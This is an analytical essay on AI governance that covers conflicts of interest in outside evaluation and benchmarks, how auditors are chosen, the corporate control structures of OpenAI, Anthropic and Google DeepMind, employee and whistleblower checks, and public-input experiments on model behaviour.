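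More honest audits changed the behaviour of Gujarat's worst polluters because a regulator was ready to punish them. Massachusetts could not use an evaluator's findings to halt AI development, so developers would have less reason to act on bad results. The evaluations could still help customers and courts.

### How outsiders test frontier models

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of outside testing in early 2026. Several of them work for organisations that would gain business if governments required audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their knowledge of current contracts is still valuable, and their description of their own field is unflattering.

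Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and philanthropists and developers provide most of the money. Most testing is voluntary. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to get outside evaluations of their riskiest models unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Testing often lasts only days and rarely more than a few weeks, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months.

Many evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely see its training data or internal workings, and often can't see the full reasoning behind its answers. Some have also faced tight limits on the number of questions they could ask, or tested models that the developer changed during the test without telling them.

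Developers also have a lot of control over what the public learns. They negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator on what it may examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. METR said none of its other published reports had needed such approval. The disclosure was helpful, but readers still cannot tell whether OpenAI changed anything important.

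Auditors can protect a developer's confidential information and still inform the public. METR read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and could then say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable, so readers no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word that it had good reasons for withholding the material.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Conflicts of interest also affect benchmarks, the standard sets of questions people use to compare models. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

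Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own test.

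When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the company may have used more computing power in December, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the same as the earlier one. But with only a verbal promise, outsiders could not rule out cheating. Epoch did arrange to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, which is a much better safeguard. If a model did far better on the problems whose solutions its developer had seen, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model on them.

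### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true level on average. New votes collected after the release would gradually correct this error, but the developer would already have received press coverage for the inflated score.

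Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data from the Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. More data could help a developer train models that suit the Arena's voters.

The Arena's operators replied that every developer could submit models for private testing, that they had published this policy in 2024, and that the paper contained factual errors. They also argued that it was not unfair for one company to submit more models than another. Letting every developer test privately is a weak defence if only large companies can afford to build dozens of versions. The critics had an interest too, since several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies at the top of the rankings. Even so, their proposed remedies would be sensible, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing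 scores.

In May 2025 the Arena's operators announced a $100 million investment led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, and they later began selling evaluations to AI developers. The Arena now depends partly on money from the companies it ranks, though its rankings can still be honest.

### What evaluators promise

Evaluators have different policies on company money, and each leaves some dependence in place.

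| | Main funding | Stated policy | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Takes no payment from developers for evaluations, but accepts free model access and computing credits | Developers can withhold unreleased models |
| Epoch AI | Grants and paid work, some of it for developers | After the FrontierMath dispute, promised to tell contributors earlier who was paying and who could see their work | Developers can commission work from someone else |
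| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes, about £66 million a year | Civil service rules on conflicts of interest | Developers grant access voluntarily, and ministers want AI investment |

METR's policy is the strictest of the three on fees, and the British institute depends least on company money. Without a law, neither can make a developer hand over a model, but evaluators could help one another by refusing contracts that restrict criticism. METR, SecureBio and six other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards.

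### Can a developer shop for a lenient auditor?

**Government-assigned auditors.** If a public body assigns auditors and pays them from a pool, an auditor gains no customers by being lenient. Developers could still offer auditors side payments or future jobs, or lobby for a weak standard that every auditor must apply. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

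After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States came close to having a public board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities. The agencies had given high ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers. The Senate voted 64 to 35 for the assignment system in 2010, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the system. An AI law that leaves the assignment of auditors to a later study could easily have the same result.

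Insurers could choose the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so this would work best for smaller harms.

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects competition among these bodies to keep costs down and encourage better methods of oversight.

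It could also encourage leniency, as Ball recognises. His main safeguard is to let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would end legal protection for all its clients. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

The strength of this safeguard depends on how likely the commission is to use it. Suppose a strict verifier costs a developer $50 million a year more than a lenient one, mostly through delays, and losing legal protection would cost it $1 billion. The lenient verifier then saves the developer money on average if the chance of revocation is below 5% a year. If the commission acted only after a disaster, the chance might be much lower.

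The commission might also hesitate to punish a verifier that served most of the industry. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four very large accounting firms remained. In 2005 American prosecutors agreed not to take one of them, KPMG, to trial over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and met other conditions. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm. Surprise inspections and smaller penalties, such as a ban on new clients, would make the threat of punishing an AI verifier more believable. Without them, Ball's scheme seems more likely than random assignment to lead verifiers to compete by being lenient.

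The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory for large developers, so the riskiest companies could not opt out. But developers could still choose lenient auditors unless the Act's regulators assigned them.

Evaluators based in AI developers' offices, as Amodei proposes, could see models that the developers use only internally and notice changes that an annual audit would miss. But working beside a developer's staff could lead evaluators to adopt the staff's views, a risk known as cultural capture.

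Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said this was because she would not change her finding. The New York Fed denied that, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, working for a public body does not guarantee that an inspector will feel free to criticise. Evaluators inside AI companies should work for someone other than the developer, move to another company every few years, and be able to report concerns without going through their manager.

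A voluntary pledge leaves the choice of auditor almost entirely to the developer. On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Japan's Sakana AI was no longer listed.

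*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call declaration, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It also reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The declaration's general section commits its signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The clause about developers is much weaker, committing them to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already chooses its evaluator and approves the report could therefore claim to be keeping its promise without changing anything.

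The promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format is more useful, because readers could see if one evaluator never found a problem in models that others criticised. But the declaration sets no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

### Terms for an independent audit

A contract cannot make up for a missing law, but it can remove many of the ways in which a developer influences an audit. It should contain at least these terms:

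1. A regulator or other independent body chooses the auditor, at random where several are qualified. The developer may object only to a specific conflict of interest.
2. A pooled fund pays a fee fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work. Nobody can reduce the fee or end the contract because of the findings.
3. The auditor discloses all money, free computing and other benefits from the developer. It sells the developer no other services, and its senior staff wait an agreed time before taking a job there.
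4. The contract lists the models, documents and staff that the auditor may examine, including versions of the model without the usual safeguards. If the developer refuses a request, the report says so.
5. The auditor gets a minimum number of weeks before release. The clock stops if access fails and restarts if the developer makes an important change to the model.
6. The auditor chooses the tests. The developer promises in writing not to train on them, and the auditor keeps some questions and answers secret.
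7. The developer registers every version it submits for testing, and the auditor reports all the results.
8. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model so that another team can repeat a random sample of the tests.
9. The auditor publishes the report by a fixed date. The developer has two weeks to point out factual errors and request cuts to protect security or trade secrets, but an independent person decides on the cuts.
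10. The auditor may warn the regulator about a serious danger at once, without the developer's permission or the risk of a lawsuit.
11. The report states which version of the model it covers and which changes would make its conclusions out of date.

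## Checking whether AGI developers can be held to account

An auditor's report changes what a developer does only if someone with power over the company acts on it. Inside the company, that is the board of directors, which answers to whoever elects it. This matters especially for developers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) because there are so few of them.

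### How few developers are there?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most capable models that the public can use. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train very large models, but theirs are generally weaker.

Universities have largely dropped out. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the beginning of this change in a 2023 *Science* article, the source of the table's first two rows. The third row comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, and the last from a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues.

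| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| New AI PhDs who take jobs in industry | about 20% in 2004 | about 70% in 2020 |
| Industry's share of notable new models | about 60% in 2023 | nearly 90% in 2024 |
| Companies' share of the computing power of known AI supercomputers | 40% in 2019 | 80% in 2025 |

The supercomputer study covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so its percentages are rough. All four rows also put all companies in one category, so they show that universities and governments have fallen behind, but not how many companies lead.

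Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That is almost eight times the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science.

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected the market to have a single leading producer or a small number of them, because training a model is very expensive but each extra answer costs little. Training a $10 billion model costs $10 per user if a billion people use it and $1,000 per user if ten million do. The three companies at the top of their survey that year are still the leaders, and none has yet driven out the others.

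The three are also less separate than they look. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Google owned about 13.4% of it and Amazon 14.6%. Microsoft, which received about 27% of OpenAI in 2025, bought Anthropic shares too. These holdings carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers have other rights by contract, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, but Zinner notes that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company.

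### What outsiders cannot see

Counts of published models leave out unreleased ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, the public could not know what the model was able to do.

Some of the most important models may never go on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company will lose to rivals otherwise. A model that did this work could be dangerous long before any customer saw it. California and New York require summaries of such risks, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

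Outsiders also have trouble checking promises about resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, after the team's two leaders had left, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received it.

### How to read a company's structure

Five questions reveal most of what matters, and the company's charter and stock market filings usually answer at least some of them:

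1. Who elects the directors? Count the seats that are filled, as well as those that exist on paper.
2. Who can remove the directors and the chief executive, and has anyone done it successfully?
3. Who can amend the rules? A guardian is weak if the people it guards against can vote it away.
4. What must managers tell the board, and how early?
5. Can anyone outside the company sue if it breaks its promises?

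### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its 2018 charter, it states that its primary duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise.

The company expected to need billions of dollars for computing, more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Vipra and Korinek report that only a minority of board members could own stakes in the subsidiary, and that those who did could not take part in some important decisions.

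On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do it. But they gave little explanation, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also owned equity they hoped to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

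OpenAI's directors may have been wrong to remove Sam Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the decision found that they had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. Even so, they had full legal authority to remove him and could not make the decision last. They also seem to have lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

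In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were already examining its plans. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated the original and revised plans and had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

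In October 2025, a restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a product's release.

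*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the attorneys general also get regular meetings about the mission and 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the nonprofit's rights. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, said one of its "silver linings" was the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission.

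The condition on separate boards is weaker. At least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If the nonprofit had eight directors, the other six could still sit on the company board they supervise.

One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to, although the result supports his pessimism.

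The conditions could also change. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen them if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to block its restructuring in court. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt it while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. Musk could sue because he had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and said it had misled him. Someone who only feared the effects of AGI would have had much more trouble bringing a case.

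### Anthropic

Anthropic tried to separate the people who choose its directors from the people who profit from the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with five "financially disinterested" members that would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board. The company reasons that ordinary corporate governance does not suit a technology with such large effects on society. At first the trust chose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

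The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, as Kingston, a business ethicist, notes. They lost that majority about a month later when Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally entitled to break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

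Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
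| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% therefore decides only three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, though one needs an additional approval. If the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. They lose that share once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

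Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a reasonable argument if the alternative is shareholders who want faster releases. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion soon after the listing, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a risky release raised the share price by 5%, each founder would gain about $1 billion. After giving away 80%, they would gain about $200 million, which is still a strong incentive to go ahead with the release.

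The trustees have no such stake, but they have other limits. They do not run the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose their own successors. They must first notify a board committee, to which Anthropic has appointed its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee has no veto, but the notice gives managers time to object.

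Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also block some major decisions, although the terms were still secret four days before the filing. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The biggest doubt is who can change these rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust is supposed to check the founders, so its power may depend on whether employees would side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

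Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' careers support his view. The trustees include the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. But a former central banker might be better than an AI researcher at saying no to a chief executive.

Somebody should arguably be able to overrule the trust. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) examines the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000, leaving an independent board to protect its social mission. The paper concludes that guardians with power over investors harmed both the investors and the mission. That could explain why Anthropic originally let a large majority of investors dismiss its trustees. But Ben & Jerry's is only one case, and a dispute at an ice-cream maker puts far fewer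 outsiders at risk than a reckless AI release. A court or an attorney general might be a better safeguard against bad trustees, because neither would profit from removing them.

Becoming a listed company made Anthropic easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation ask a court to enforce its duty to balance profit with its public purpose, but they must together own at least 2% of the company. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the $83 Anthropic (2026) sold them for. However, courts rarely second-guess how directors balance profit with public purpose, and people who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case.

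### Google DeepMind

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never publicly named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they did not want one corporation to control AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

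Google also had a case, because it had funded DeepMind's research through losses of more than £400 million a year and had to answer to its own shareholders. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so the board to examine is that of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes and can therefore elect every director. No trust or nonprofit limits their control of the laboratory. Outsiders can work out who is in charge without seeing any confidential agreement.

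### Can employees act as a check?

Employees see the unreleased models, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The letter was addressed to the government, so it did not test whether staff can stop their own employers. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. But Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing the next month to mean that the company would accept evaluators inside it unilaterally and would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

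Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

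On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Leaving deprives a developer of skill and of the credibility that respected safety researchers lend it, and it also frees people to speak.

The case for staying is that someone has to test the models, and a developer might replace a cautious researcher with a less cautious one. Someone who leaves also stops seeing new evidence, and after a year may know little about the company's current models. The case is strongest for people who can delay a release or report a danger to someone outside management, and much weaker for a researcher whose warnings managers ignore.

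Contracts can stop former employees from criticising AI developers. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic later admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

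California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. But the law does not cover most other employees or protect warnings given to journalists. Other employees who discover a danger may have to rely on more general laws, many of which protect reports of illegal conduct but not reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

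### Which checks have stopped management?

| Check | What management wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's employees, 2018 | To keep analysing drone footage for the Pentagon in Project Maven | Thousands objected, and Google let the contract end |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | To keep Altman as chief executive | The board dismissed him, but he returned within five days |
| Two attorneys general, 2025 | To end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI | OpenAI dropped that part of its plan |
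| Musk's lawsuit, 2025 | To restructure OpenAI | The restructuring went ahead |
| US Commerce Department, 2026 | To keep two Anthropic models online | Anthropic disabled them for 18 days |
| Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee | Unknown | No clear public example |

The attorneys general have the best record among the checks on governance. OpenAI needed them to consent to its restructuring, or at least not to object, and could not hire someone else to consent instead. They were not the only cause of the changes to the plan, since former employees, charities and Musk were also attacking it, and they did not stop the restructuring.

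Employees have power, but they use it for their own ends, which may include a higher share price. In 2018, Google employees opposed Project Maven, a contract that was tiny compared with the company's revenue. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign to get their chief executive reinstated. Companies can also reverse concessions they make to staff. After the Maven protests, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

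The Commerce Department was the only one of these checks to take a frontier model away from its users.

The empty row for the trust and the safety committee may understate their influence. Managers who expect a refusal may never propose a dangerous release, and a private warning may be enough to delay one. Anthropic and OpenAI could provide evidence of this by publishing each year how many releases these bodies delayed or changed, without the sensitive details. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether managers respect these bodies or ignore them.

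## Giving the public a say in AGI research

Directors, trustees, attorneys general and employees can restrain an AGI developer, but most people who would live with the results belong to none of these groups. Proposals to include everyone else often call for "democratising AI". Companies also use the phrase to promote their products, so it helps to ask what they are offering to share.

### Four meanings of democratisation

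Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings:

- Democratising use lets more people use AI, for example through a free chatbot.
- Democratising development lets more people build or change AI models, for example by downloading their weights.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI earns, through taxes, donations or a "windfall clause". A company that adopts such a clause promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, such as 1% of the world's economic output.
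- Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI, including decisions about its use, development and profits.

A company can let more people use its AI while concentrating control over the company in fewer hands. OpenAI gave millions of people access to a capable language model when it released ChatGPT free of charge in November 2022. In December 2024 it proposed ending the control that its nonprofit, which had a duty to humanity, held over the business, though anyone could still have used the chatbot. Similarly, Anthropic's stock market listing now lets ordinary investors share in its profits, but the founders kept control of the general vote.

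Sometimes the goals conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI drug-discovery tool that someone could also use to find new poisons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it themselves. A well-informed public might therefore license a few laboratories to use the tool and ensure that everyone could get the medicines. That decision would restrict use but still be democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, and suggest that people who only mean wider access should say "broad accessibility" instead.

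### Should people have a say in the risks they face?

An AGI developer's mistake could harm people who never bought its products. The democratic argument is that people exposed to a decision's risks should have a say in it. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that neither company owners, experts nor politicians can make such decisions alone.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly every decision, because almost any decision might affect almost anybody. A narrower version, under which people have a say if a risk is serious and they cannot avoid it, is easier to defend. AGI research meets that test if its developers' own warnings are even partly right.

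Consumers already have some say, as some people point out, because they can stop paying for a chatbot they dislike. But they cannot opt out of exposure to a disease that somebody else designs with it, and they know nothing about models that a developer uses only internally. Their influence also depends on how much they spend. A business that buys $10 million of AI a year has as much influence as about 42,000 people who each pay $20 a month.

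A better reply is that elected governments already make these decisions. Voters can remove a legislator who handles AI badly, but not a citizen chosen by lottery for an assembly. Seger and colleagues also point out that using existing institutions avoids having to invent new ones. However, elected governments answer only to their own voters. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where the leading developers are based, and a Kenyan exposed to the same risks has no vote there. For Americans, the argument mainly supports protecting legislatures from lobbying, but it does not give people in other countries a say.

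The public also lacks expertise. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model would bring a cancer treatment forward by a year and raise the yearly chance of a pandemic from 2% to 2.1%. People need training to check those figures, but training can't establish whether the treatment is worth the risk.

Citizens' assemblies try to combine public and expert judgement. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the wider population, and give them time to question experts. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended allowing it. In May 2018, about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The objection that the public knows too little is therefore stronger against quick surveys than against assemblies, though nobody has shown that an assembly could keep up with AI research.

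### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a written set of principles for their behaviour. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, to test what would happen if the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

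The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted irrelevant comments. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

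An algorithm then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the proportions of the two groups that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement had to score at least 0.723 to be kept. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.665 and fail, although about 86% of all participants supported it. This formula gave the smaller group considerable power to block the larger one, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

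The formula also removed some of the hardest questions. The constitution left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about both.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial information and on the needs of people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

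The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant difference in harmlessness, apparently in favour of Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary of the same experiment, reports no significant difference.

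The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it noticeably less capable. But Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the question, so participants could choose rules for a chatbot but not decide whether anyone should build a more powerful one. The organisers also discarded a proposal to restrict AI use by people with criminal records, which many would call a political opinion rather than an irrelevant comment.

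The result did not bind Anthropic, which used the full public constitution only in small research models. It later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For the new constitution it published in 2026, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it does not mention a public vote.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

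In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

One team produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and they were outvoted.

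OpenAI followed the grants with a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers using the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

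The high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and used its own model to interpret the rules. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

### Dialogues and assemblies in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have reached more people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six "global dialogues" that the organization held in 2025. In these, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

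The project says that Meta, Cohere and several governments used the findings, but does not identify a decision that the dialogues changed. Google's charitable arm helps fund the project, and Anthropic and OpenAI are partners, so it has some of the same ties to developers as the evaluators do.

Companies had more direct control over a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, both of which assume that companies will build agents: how people should use them, and where users see the most value in them.

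The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* asked people to discuss questions drawn from Colorado's AI act and compared the participants with control groups. In Europe, a citizens' panel on "democratic resilience" made 23 recommendations in November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). Technology was only one of the panel's subjects.

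| | Participants | Who chose the questions | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global dialogues, 2025 | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | The Collective Intelligence Project | Companies and governments could use or ignore them |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Stanford and the companies | Advice to the companies |
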